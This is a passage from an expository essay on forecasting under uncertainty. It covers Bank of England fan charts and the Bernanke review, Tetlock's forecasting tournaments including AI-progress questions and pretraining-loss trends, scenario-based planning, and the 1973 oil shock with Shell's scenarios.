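Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, tested the charts from 2004 to early 2025. For each outcome, they found the share of the forecast distribution that lay below it. If the forecasts are well calibrated, a tenth of the outcomes should fall in each tenth of the distribution. The inflation charts passed all three versions of the test that covered all horizons together. The growth charts passed only one, and did better for the next few quarters than for later ones.

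The inflation charts probably passed even with the early 2020s included partly because the surge was one long episode, and the tests allow for errors that come in runs. The tests also take little account of how far a result lies beyond the bands, so inflation of 7% and inflation of 11% may count almost equally against a chart whose top band ends at 5%.

Economics Observatory compares the Bank's February 2022 fan chart with what followed. The Bank published the chart three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, and inflation reached 11.1% that October, above the top of the fan. The committee had assigned a 10% probability to inflation falling outside the bands, whether above or below. If the risks were balanced, the probability of inflation above the top band was about 5%, and the probability of it reaching 11.1% was lower still.

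Forecasts from mid-2021 were worse. Inflation peaked more than 8 points above them, according to the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). Even with a standard deviation of 2 points, much wider than in the 1998 example, the chance of a miss that large under a bell curve is about one in 30,000. No committee has the evidence for such a figure, which comes entirely from the shape of the curve. Leaving the last 10% off the chart at least avoids displaying it.

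### Why past errors gave the wrong width

In a 2024 review for the Bank, Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, compared its errors with those of other central banks. The figures below are typical errors in forecasting inflation one year ahead, in percentage points. (They are root mean squared errors, which give extra weight to large misses.)

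| Period | Bank of England | Range for five other central banks |
|---|---|---|
| **2015 to 2019** | 0.64 | 0.38 to 1.02 |
| **Early 2020 to early 2021** | 1.02 | 0.46 to 1.30 |
| **Mid-2021 to autumn 2023** | 4.60 | 3.07 to 5.01 |

If a forecaster had set the width from the errors of 2015 to 2019, a 90% band would have extended about 1.05 points each way. If errors then followed a bell curve with the spread of the third period, that band would have contained only 18% of the results. The Bank used a longer record, going back to 2004, so its bands were wider than this. They were probably wider than the calm years needed, but still too narrow for 2022.

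Adding the bad years to the record does not solve the problem. Pooling all three periods gives a typical error of about 2.7 points, which is four times the error in the calm years but only a little over half the error in the inflationary years. Bands of that width would be too wide for another calm period and too narrow for another inflationary one. Past errors give the right width only if the process that produces them stays the same, and a trend break changes that process.

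The surge was partly a shock and partly, it seems, a trend break. According to the Bank of England, higher energy prices explain about half of the peak error, and other global forces explain most of the rest. In *Central reservations*, a June 2026 speech, Taylor points out that the central forecast is a "what-if" exercise. The committee assumes that energy prices will follow the path in futures markets, so its forecast can be wrong just because energy prices take a different path. This excuses the central forecast more than the bands. Their width is based on all past errors, including those caused by wrong assumptions about energy prices, so it should already allow for some such surprises.

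After 2022 the Bank's forecasts for inflation and wages were repeatedly too low, which the energy shock alone cannot explain. The Bank's evaluation suggests that high inflation fed into wages, and that firms and workers may have made longer-lasting changes to how they set prices and pay. The Bank's main model had also assumed that people would always expect inflation to return to 2% in the long run, which pulled its forecasts back towards the target.

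Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, argue that unpredictable shocks explain only some of the forecast failures, and that slow reactions also mattered. They show that a run of large and growing one-step-ahead forecast errors in the same direction contains enough information to estimate the new trend. If errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, six in a row will have the same sign only about 3% of the time. A run like this is therefore a useful signpost that can prompt a forecaster to rethink the model long before there are enough results to recalibrate the bands.

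The Bank's evaluation found its forecasts at least as accurate over the past decade as those of the average outside forecaster and several statistical models, and *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also found the Bank's inflation forecasts accurate by common benchmarks. But a forecaster can be more accurate than all others and still publish bands that are much too narrow.

### Bernanke's case for scenarios

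The Bank commissioned its review from Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, who published it in April 2024. He attended the committee's meetings and held about sixty interviews. He thought it defensible to start from past forecast errors when setting the bands, but found that the committee's adjustments to the width and skew had little or no explicit basis in data, so the charts conveyed "a false sense of precision". Some of these adjustments were large. Exante Data's *Who knew about the skew?* quotes Deputy Governor Dave Ramsden, who in November 2022 described a "historically large skew" as the Bank's way of quantifying the risk of higher inflation.

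The charts for inflation, growth and unemployment were also not systematically consistent with one another, though a change in the risks to one should affect the others. Making them consistent would require hundreds of simulations, and Bernanke warned that such simulations are invalid if the distribution of shocks is unstable. Most of the journalists and investors he interviewed thought the charts did little to inform the public. He recommended eliminating them and publishing the record of past forecast errors with a written description of the risks.

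He also wanted the Bank to publish scenarios alongside the central forecast, much as companies had long used them to test business plans. He argued that the Bank could not explain its choice of interest rate with a single forecast, because the forecast does not show what would happen under a different rate. A single forecast can also rest on assumptions that the committee does not believe. In August 2022 the Bank forecast high inflation and a long recession partly because its rules required it to assume that the government would not help households with their energy bills, when almost everyone expected that it would.

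A scenario can replace such an assumption, or show what would follow if the committee had misunderstood how the economy works. If the Bank also shows how it would change interest rates in each scenario, investors and the public can better anticipate its decisions. The committee can also use scenarios to decide how much to guard against a risk, for instance by setting rates a little higher than the central forecast requires when high inflation is the greater danger.

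That last use needs some idea of how likely the danger is. Bernanke accepts this and asks the committee to be clear about the costs and subjective probabilities behind its decisions. But he says it can describe them in words. His criticism applies most strongly to the skew, which was based only on judgement.

### What the Bank publishes in 2026

MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis* reported that the Bank said it would accept all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations, but the Bank still publishes fan charts. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November bases their width on forecast errors since 2004, excluding those from the pandemic, and the committee no longer uses the skew to express its view of the risks. Excluding the pandemic errors makes sense if nothing similar will happen within three years, but assuming so is also a judgement about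 probability.

The war in the Middle East tested the new approach. In April 2026, with energy prices highly uncertain, the Bank replaced its single forecast with three scenarios, as Reuters (2026) reported. In the mildest scenario, inflation peaked at a little over 3.5% at the end of the year. Actual inflation had already reached 3.5% by November, and the Bank expected it to be about 5% by the middle of 2027.

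The November report has a central projection, which most of the committee considers a reasonable baseline, and two scenarios. All three assume that interest rates follow the path financial markets expect. For each one, the Bank's staff also calculated the interest rates that would best balance inflation, output and changes in the rate itself. The last column compares these rates with those for the central projection, on average over the forecast.

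| | Inflation at end of 2027 | Inflation at end of 2028 | Difference in best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Central projection** | 4.0% | 2.0% | – |
| **Adverse inflation** (energy prices rise again and push up wages and prices) | 5.5% | 3.0% | +0.7 points |
| **Weaker demand** (households and firms cut spending) | 3.6% | 1.2% | −0.5 points |

The Bank gives no probabilities for the scenarios. The committee uses them to see how policy might have to change if events depart from the central projection, and it considers the calculated rates but is not bound by them. In November it voted 8–1 to raise Bank Rate from 3.75% to 4%, with the dissenter preferring 4.25%.

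How much do the missing weights matter? Suppose that one member gives the adverse scenario 25% and weaker demand 15%, with the rest on the central projection, and that the harm from a wrong rate grows with the square of the error. The best rate is then the weighted average, which is

0.25 × 0.7 − 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.10 points

above the rate for the central projection. A member who reverses the two weights would want a rate 0.02 points below it. They disagree about which danger is greater, but their preferred rates differ by only about half of the usual quarter-point step. The averages hide larger differences at particular dates, but the committee meets eight times a year and can correct its course. A company that has built the wrong power station cannot.

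Some of the uncertainty is about the model itself. The November report collects studies in which a rate change has its greatest effect on inflation after anything from about nine months to four years. The committee can wait for evidence that energy costs are feeding into wages if the delay is short, but waiting is dangerous if it is long. The Bank's staff suggest that acting early may be "a more robust strategy" than assuming that higher rates could quickly undo the damage later. Robust planning relies on the same reasoning, which does not require a probability for each possible delay.

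### Whether to keep the probabilities

The best argument for publishing probabilities is that outsiders can check them. Aikman and colleagues needed two decades of the Bank's published numbers to show that its growth charts were poorly calibrated. Nobody will be able to run that check on the adverse inflation scenario, because it has no probability attached. Weighting the risks also left a record of each judgement, which Britton and colleagues hoped would later show how well the committee had identified the risks. Without weights, critics cannot examine those judgements, and Fitzsimmons made the same complaint about defence planning.

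There is also some evidence that the judgement was useful. Aikman and colleagues, three of whom work at the Bank, compared the fan charts with a statistical method that changes the width and skew according to current conditions, such as oil prices and expected inflation. The fan charts were more accurate for inflation at almost every horizon. The statistical method was usually more accurate for extreme growth results, at least from a year ahead. Bernanke may be right that the adjustments lacked a clear basis, but the statistical method has a clearer one and was still generally less accurate on inflation.

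However, the bands failed in 2022, when people most needed to know how high inflation might go. The committee also influences the inflation it forecasts. If inflation two years ahead lands near the centre of the chart, this may be because the committee changed interest rates to bring it there, so the result is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than a correct rain forecast. In September 2026 the committee judged that the risks to inflation were tilted upwards, but the current fan chart, from November, does not show this.

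The Bank could keep the width, publish the scenarios and add rough weights, but it would first have to define the scenarios as ranges. In the adverse scenario, oil averages about 30% and gas a little over 50% above the central path. Prices will almost certainly never follow that exact path, so its probability is practically zero. Members could instead give odds that, for example, oil will average at least 20% above the central path over the next year, and anyone could check the outcome a year later.

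## Forecasting tournaments: how far ahead probabilities carry information

If the Bank of England put odds on the next year's oil price, it would get one result a year, far too few to show whether its members judge such risks well. Forecasting tournaments produce results much faster. The organisers put the same questions to many people, such as whether a certain president will leave office by June, collect their probabilities, and score them once the outcomes are known. The events do not have to resemble one another because, as Knight suggested, a forecaster's own record can serve as the reference class. After a few hundred questions, that record shows fairly well whether events the forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

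Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has worked on the best-known of these studies since the 1980s. Most of the questions were about events months or a few years away, but a small number were about events 25 years away, and their outcomes are now known.

### Experts against simple rules

For his first large study, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock asked specialists for the probabilities of events one, three and five years ahead, both in their own fields and in others. The questions covered changes of leader, government policies and economic indicators. The specialists answered on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and Tetlock scored their answers with the Brier score and other measures.

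Specialists struggled to beat informed outsiders even on their own subjects. They also had trouble beating a simple rule that used the past frequency of each kind of event as its probability. For example, if a tenth of leaders had lost office in a typical year, the rule would give every leader a 10% chance of losing it.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the study never showed that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, though reviewers often summed it up that way. The study found that accuracy fell as events became more distant, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the subject. Its main data included no forecasts beyond five years, so it could not show that such forecasts were useless.

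### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government agency, began a series of tournaments in which university teams competed to forecast world events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers and asked them for numerical probabilities on a website. IARPA wrote the questions, such as who would win Russia's 2012 presidential election, whether China's economy would grow faster than a certain rate in a given quarter, and whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. It chose topics that mattered for foreign policy, whether or not they suited statistical models.

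The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams. It also gave a random subset an hour of online training in how to use past frequencies, extrapolate from data and avoid common errors of judgement. At the end of each year it named the top 2% "superforecasters". They generally stayed ahead in later years, which would be unlikely if they had only been lucky. They knew a fair amount about foreign policy and were good with numbers, but were not necessarily experts in any particular subject.

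In the first year the team also compared training in probability with training in scenarios. One group of forecasters learned to look for reference classes and average several estimates, another learned to imagine more possible futures and set them out in decision trees, and a third received no training. Barbara Mellers, who led the project with Tetlock, reported with colleagues in 2014 that the group trained in probability forecast most accurately. This counts against using scenarios to estimate the odds of events a few months away. But planners mostly use scenarios to prepare for events they might otherwise overlook, and the trial did not test that use.

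The project won IARPA's competition by averaging its volunteers' forecasts, with more weight for people with good records, and then moving the average towards 0 or 1. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of a talk by Tetlock, if everyone puts the chance at about 66%, the real chance is probably higher. Suppose two people start from even odds, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that raises the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. Someone who had both pieces would put the odds at 4 to 1, or 80%. If the two had read the same newspaper, the right answer would still be 67%, so the adjustment should be smaller the more their information overlaps.

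### What vague words lose

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, opens with this story and then uses the Good Judgment Project's data to measure how much accuracy forecasts lose when such phrases replace numbers.

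They took 888,328 forecasts made by 1,832 people on 380 questions between 2011 and 2015. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into bins, rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its bin, and scored it again. With two bins, which correspond to phrases like "we judge that it will" or "will not", a forecast of 90% becomes 75%. With three bins, it becomes 83%. The seven bins in the table are those that US intelligence guidelines attach to terms such as "unlikely" and "almost certain". The table shows how much this rounding worsened the Brier score on the median question.

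| | Seven official terms | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Untrained people working alone** | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| **Trained people working in groups** | 0.9% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| **Superforecasters** | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |
| **All forecasters** | 0.9% | 7.3% | 22.1% |

Rounding made every group less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most. The superforecasters' percentage losses are so large partly because their errors were already small. On a Brier score that runs from 0 to 1, someone who gives a 2% chance to an event that does not happen has an error of 0.0004. If two-bin rounding turns the 2% into 25%, the error becomes 0.0625, about 156 times as large.

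For most forecasters, seven well-chosen categories were almost as good as exact percentages. The results therefore support using numbers instead of "likely", but not debating whether a probability is 62% or 64%. With only two categories, the director of the electricity company, whose break-even point was a two-thirds chance of high demand, could make a costly mistake. "Likely" has a midpoint of 75%, which favours the large station, but the adviser may have meant 55%, which is below the break-even point.

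Vague words probably do more harm than the table suggests. Friedman and colleagues rounded numbers that people had already given, so their calculation leaves out differences in what people take a term to mean, such as the one between Kennedy and his generals.

On average, people made these forecasts 76 days before the question closed. The losses did not come only from the shortest-range forecasts, but the data don't cover forecasts made many years ahead.

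### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years ahead

Many people doubt that such distant probabilities mean anything. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, an online forum post, argues that long-range tournament forecasts "read more like opinion polls", because the outcome depends on more conditions with every added year. Anecdotes do not settle the matter because, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* observes, optimists list old predictions that came true and pessimists list ones that failed.

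Tetlock had asked small groups some long-range questions in 1988 and 1997, almost as a sideline. He asked how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked whether certain borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The last forecasts could be checked in 2022.

Tetlock and colleagues chose nuclear and border questions to give forecasters "a sporting chance", because both subjects change slowly and researchers know something about what drives them. The lists left out very easy cases such as Iceland. Over 25 years, the answer was yes for 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions.

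The table gives Brier scores averaged over the three horizons, again on the 0-to-1 scale. The last column gives the score for forecasting the overall frequency of yes answers on every question. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance, so this is a demanding benchmark.

| | Specialists | Other forecasters | Overall frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.077 |
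| **Borders** | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.128 |

Expertise greatly improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not forecasts about borders. Nuclear specialists had less than half the error of a forecast that used the overall frequency. Border specialists had about a quarter less error than that forecast, as did the other forecasters on both subjects.

Distance also mattered much less for nuclear weapons. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to three commentators, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) measure how well forecasters separated the countries where something happened from the rest. Their score is roughly the chance that forecasters gave a higher probability to a country where the event happened than to one where it did not, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25, while non-specialists scored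 0.93 and 0.89. On borders, both groups fell from about 0.86 to 0.75, so even the five-year border forecasts separated countries less well than the 25-year nuclear ones.

In the 25-year forecasts, the specialists and the other forecasters expected nearly the same number of new nuclear powers, but the specialists were much better at identifying which ones. The average probabilities for all the countries and groups on the lists add up to about 3.8 new nuclear powers for the specialists and about 4.0 for the others. The specialists gave Pakistan, North Korea and India probabilities of 71%, 72% and 75%, against 51%, 52% and 54% from the others, and all three countries tested weapons. They also gave lower probabilities than the others to Iraq, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, none of which tested weapons. They were less accurate than the others on Iran, to which they gave 52% and the others 46%.

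Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, suggests that nuclear proliferation has more regular causes than border changes do. To build a bomb, a country needs certain materials, skills and money, and a government that thinks the benefits exceed the penalties. A specialist can check these one by one. Borders change for all sorts of local reasons, and few people could know enough about separatists in Canada, Nigeria and Iraq to forecast all three. Another commentator, Etel Solingen, thinks that non-specialists relied too much on a single theory, that states with dangerous neighbours will want the bomb. That would fit Tetlock's first study, in which people who drew on many ideas forecast better than people who applied one big theory.

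This evidence is thin, as Tetlock and colleagues admit. Only 13 people, including four nuclear specialists, took part in 1988, and 34, including eleven specialists, took part in 1997. There were only three new nuclear powers to predict. In their reply to the commentators, Tetlock and colleagues report that a government acting whenever a specialist's five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of the cases, with false alarms 4% of the time. But the only case within five years was Pakistan, which tested a bomb in 1998, so the 82% probably means that nine of the eleven specialists gave Pakistan at least 30%. The statistical tests also treat the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts for a country as separate observations, although one explosion can settle all three.

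The scale also had no values between 0 and 0.1, and 65% of the forecasters' answers were zero. A planner deciding whether to pay for a hedge against a rare disaster may need to know whether its chance is 1% or 5%, and forecasters could not have recorded that difference. Tetlock also asked in 1997 how likely it was that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 100 years, and the answers cannot be scored until 2097.

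Even so, the nuclear results are good evidence that 25-year probabilities can carry information. They suggest that long-range forecasting can work when the causes are few, known and stable. For instance, an event with a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period has about a 41% chance of happening at least once in 25 years, but only if the rate does not change, and in some fields it changes quickly.

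### Artificial intelligence and a break in the trend

In 2022, Tetlock and colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports its first results. Superforecasters and subject specialists forecast dangers to humanity over the coming century, then worked in teams and tried to persuade one another. The organisers added questions about the next few years, including several on progress in artificial intelligence, so that they could score some forecasts sooner.

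One question was when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025, years earlier than either the superforecasters or the AI specialists had typically expected, though the specialists' forecasts were closer. Both groups also underestimated how fast AI systems would improve on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

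Forecasters with excellent records on questions a few months ahead went wrong together at three years, whereas the nuclear specialists had done well at 25 years. An unlikely event does not prove that the people who called it unlikely were badly calibrated. One wrong belief about the pace of AI would also produce several misses in the same direction, so they do not count as independent failures. But the weakness that matters to a planner is that one shared error can cause so many misses.

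By 2026, outsiders could see a change of pace in one series of measurements. Companies build a language model in stages, and in the first, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how developers measure the result. They give the model "I really like" and look up the probability it assigned to the word that actually came next, "chocolate". They repeat this for all *N* tokens in a test text and calculate

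loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect one would have a loss of zero. The measure, also called log-perplexity, is itself a way of scoring probability forecasts.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. In an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*) fitted two straight lines to 13 models and found a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to the correct token therefore grew at annual rates of about 2% before the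 break and about 17% after it.

Extending the old line from February would have led a forecaster to expect very little change by the end of the year. Trend breaks mislead forecasters in this way, but whether this was one is still disputed, because a trend break has to last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commentator on the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements all at once. If so, the early line was unusually flat, the later one is unusually steep, and neither is a good guide. The average fall across both lines has been roughly 0.05 a year since 2022, so a forecaster could reasonably expect a fall of 0.02, 0.05 or 0.16 in 2027, depending on which explanation they believe.

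The measurements are also open to doubt. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI itself says the test sample is small. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is unlikely. The size of the change also depends on how one draws the lines. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll (2026), METR gives a range of four to ten times and finds no break at the same date in two indexes of model capabilities.

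Progress in those abilities seems to have sped up earlier. Epoch AI's April 2026 report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. A planner would have had to track test results to notice this change and the loss to notice the later one.

### Turning scenarios into questions

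If forecasters do well on precise questions about the near future, and scenarios help people imagine a distant one, a planner might use both. Supporters of scenario planning, which the oil company Shell made famous, and supporters of probabilistic forecasting often see each other as rivals. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) argued in *A Better Crystal Ball*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*, that planners should start with scenarios and then look for clusters of short-term questions whose answers would show which scenario was arriving. Forecasters estimate probabilities for those answers and never have to give one for a whole scenario.

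In 2026 RAND and the forecasting website Metaculus published a detailed version, called integrated strategic forecasting. It has five steps:

1. The organisers agree on the topic, the time span and who will use the results.
2. Planners write scenarios in the usual way and break them down into drivers, the forces that would bring each scenario about, and signals, the visible signs that a driver is at work. They turn the signals into questions with a clear answer and a closing date, and keep those most likely to affect a decision.
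3. They arrange the questions on a map that links each one to its signal and driver.
4. Forecasters give probabilities and reasons, and update them as news arrives. The planners feed these back into the scenarios. If a question ends in a surprising way, they look again at the assumptions behind the scenario.
5. They brief the decision-makers, ideally in time for the regular planning cycle, and begin again.

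The electricity company could start with a scenario in which households leave the grid. One driver would be cheap storage, and a signal of it would be the price of home batteries. The company could then ask, "Will the average price of a home battery fall by at least 20% by the end of next year?" This question can be scored if it also names the source of the price, whereas "Will storage get cheaper?" is too vague to score.

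To choose between questions, the planners estimate what an answer would be worth. Suppose the director puts the chance of high demand at 75%. The large station then has an expected value of 70 million and the small one 65 million, if we leave unlisted shocks aside. Suppose also that the fall in battery prices has a 20% chance of happening if demand is going to be high and a 60% chance if it is going to be low. The overall chance of a yes is

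0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 30%.

After a yes, the chance of high demand drops to 0.15/0.30 = 50%, and the company should build the small station, which is then worth 50 million. After a no, it rises to 0.60/0.70 = 86%, and the company should build the large one, worth about 83 million. The average over the two answers is

0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 82.9 = 73 million.

This is 3 million more than the company can expect if it builds now, so it should wait for the answer if a year's delay costs less than 3 million. If the answer to a question could move the chance of high demand only to 70% or 80%, the company would build the large station in either case, so the question would be worth nothing for this decision, however well people forecast it.

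The result depends heavily on the 20% and the 60%, which cannot be checked in a tournament. Forecasters can learn within a year whether they were right about battery prices, but nobody will know for decades how closely those prices were tied to demand for electricity. If the 60% should have been 30%, a yes would lower the chance of high demand only to two-thirds, the break-even point, and the company would gain nothing by waiting.

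### Whether the questions that can be scored are the ones that matter

The political scientist Paul Poast makes a broader complaint in *Prediction in International Relations Is Hard, Sometimes* (2023), his commentary on the 25-year study, that a probability is much less useful to a government than knowing what would raise or lower it. A government told that Iran has a 30% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power next year would want to know whether that chance would fall if the United States lifted its most resented sanctions, or if it threatened an attack. Tetlock and colleagues accept that there is a wide gap between what forecasting researchers can offer and what specialists in world politics need.

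Tournament organisers can ask conditional questions, such as how likely Iran is to get a nuclear weapon if sanctions end. But they cannot score forecasts for a policy that the United States does not choose, just as the COVID-19 modellers' projections could not be scored for vaccination policies that were not adopted. Forecasters who do well on the questions that can be scored may deserve some trust on the others, though that is an inference from their general record.

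OpenAI's loss figures illustrate Poast's worry. A question about next year's loss would be easy to score but would leave out a great deal. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not have shown what the models could do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

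A measurement can also become less informative once people act on it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes the loss as a shared measure for safety standards. AI companies would agree on limits and not pass one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response from the rival company Anthropic, welcomes the exchange of data but sees drawbacks in a limit based on loss alone. Lorica explains that such a limit would give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the loss does not capture.

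The best reply is that planners can ask many small questions instead of one. Loss, test results and the share of research done by AI systems would together have given a better picture than any of them alone. Unscored judgements are also worse than they look. A general who speaks of "a fair chance" is addressing the question that matters, but the president cannot tell what the general means, and nobody can check afterwards whether the judgement was good.

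This reply works only for futures that give some measurable sign before they arrive. Planners write the questions from their scenarios, so no question will ask about an invention that nobody has imagined, but the invention may still affect the outcome of another question. If battery prices fall twice as fast as anyone forecast, the director has a reason to look for the cause, much as the Bank of England could have taken a run of errors in one direction as a warning.

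Nobody seems to have tested the full method of combining scenarios with forecasts, which RAND and Metaculus present as exploratory. The Good Judgment Project tested one half, forecasting precise questions over months, but its trial of scenario training did not combine the two halves. A fair test would randomly assign teams to use scenarios, forecasts or both on similar planning problems, then compare their decisions. Researchers could score the short-term questions within a year, but they would have to wait much longer to learn whether the answers had pointed to the right scenario. Open Philanthropy gives that delay, of ten years or more, as the reason good experiments on long-range forecasting are hard to learn from.

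## The 1973 oil shock: Shell's scenarios and the electricity forecasts

Enough time has passed to judge some long-range plans from the early 1970s. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers cut output and stopped supplying the United States and several other countries. By January, crude oil had risen from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12. American electricity companies were then building power stations on the assumption that an old trend would continue. The Anglo-Dutch oil company Shell had recently begun to plan with scenarios, and its account of how they helped has made the company the standard example in the field.

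### Seven per cent a year

American electricity demand grew by 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972 but by only 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982. According to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 study of nuclear power for the US Congress, most utilities in the early 1970s forecast demand by extending past trends, without accounting for economic growth or the price of electricity. A utility that assumed in 1973 that demand would keep growing at the old rate for ten years would have forecast 54% more demand than it got.

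Extending the trend had worked well for a long time. In 1956 the United Nations forecast the world's electricity demand, assuming growth of more than 7% a year until 1975. BNN Bloomberg (2021) found the forecast 7% too low for 1975 but almost 49% too high for 2000. The forecast for 1975 succeeded because the trend lasted those nineteen years. After 1975 the assumed growth rate was too high by nearly two percentage points, which is hard to notice in any one year but compounds to about 60% over 25 years.

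Utilities were slow to accept that it had broken. The North American Electric Reliability Council, an industry body, began publishing their combined ten-year forecasts in 1974. *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989) notes that the forecasts were too high and that the industry cut the expected growth rate year after year. The figures below come from *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, a brief from NREL, a US government energy laboratory.

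| Year of forecast | 1977 | 1979 | 1981 | 1983 | 1985 | 1989 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected growth per year over the next ten years** | 5.7% | 4.7% | 3.4% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 1.9% | 2.0% |

Electricity demand grew by about 3% a year in the 1980s. In 1977 utilities had forecast nearly twice that rate, but by the mid-1980s their forecasts were too low.

The utilities cut their electricity forecasts eight times in a row between 1977 and 1985. Like the Bank of England's later run of errors, these cuts were a sign that the model needed rethinking, but many utilities at first thought the slow growth was an anomaly.

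National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts* gives two possible reasons for the errors: the economy slowed unexpectedly, and forecasters either thought higher electricity prices would not last or underestimated how much customers would respond to them. After falling for twenty years, the real price of electricity rose by about 4% a year from 1970 to 1982. If each 1% rise in price eventually cuts demand by half a per cent, the price increase alone would take two percentage points off annual demand growth, nearly half of the slowdown. The price seems to have started rising before the oil shock, so a utility that used it as a signpost might have had some warning.

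### The power stations nobody needed

Utilities cancelled more than 100 nuclear units between 1972 and 1983. They had already spent at least $50 million at each of 26 sites, and almost $10 billion across those sites, in 1982 dollars. Falling forecasts of electricity demand were one cause, and rising costs were another. In real terms, stations due in the 1980s cost more than five times as much as those completed in 1971.

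The Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities in the north-west, suffered from both problems. In the 1970s it began building five nuclear power stations because it expected demand to outgrow the region's dams. The estimated cost of the five passed $20 billion while the demand forecasts fell, and the group finished only one. In 1983 Washington's supreme court released the state's utilities from their contracts to pay for two of the abandoned stations. The group then defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, the largest municipal default in American history at that time.

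Long construction times made the forecasting error more expensive. If a utility builds enough capacity for ten years of growth at 7.1%, but demand grows at 2.6%, that capacity will meet growth for almost 27 years. If it builds for only five years of growth at a time, the capacity will last about 13 years. Coal stations took 40 to 50% less time to build than nuclear ones, which was one reason utilities came to prefer them.

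Utilities were also obliged to meet demand, and shortages are costly too, so some spare capacity was a sensible hedge. But the average margin over peak demand rose from about 21% in 1973 to about 33% in 1982, even after all the cancellations.

### How Pierre Wack built scenarios

Shell's method grew out of military planning. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, described in detail how a nuclear war might begin and what would follow, because he wanted officials to think about it. In a 1967 book, he and a colleague defined a scenario as a "hypothetical sequence of events leading to a possible future" (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018, *The Scenario Planning Paradox*). Kahn left RAND to found the Hudson Institute, which sold such methods to companies. According to Turnbull's *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (2022), Shell was an early client.

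Since 1965 Shell had used a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue. Its studies of the year 2000 suggested that oil could not keep expanding as it had. Pierre Wack, a planner from Shell's French company, joined the London team in 1971. In *Scenarios* (Wack 1985), he admits that his early attempts failed. In France he had combined two uncertainties, plentiful or scarce natural gas and a strict or liberal oil law, into four scenarios, which gave managers only obvious and conflicting advice. Four scenarios for the whole company fared no better in 1971. Wack concluded that listing the outcomes of obvious uncertainties gives managers nothing to exercise their judgement on.

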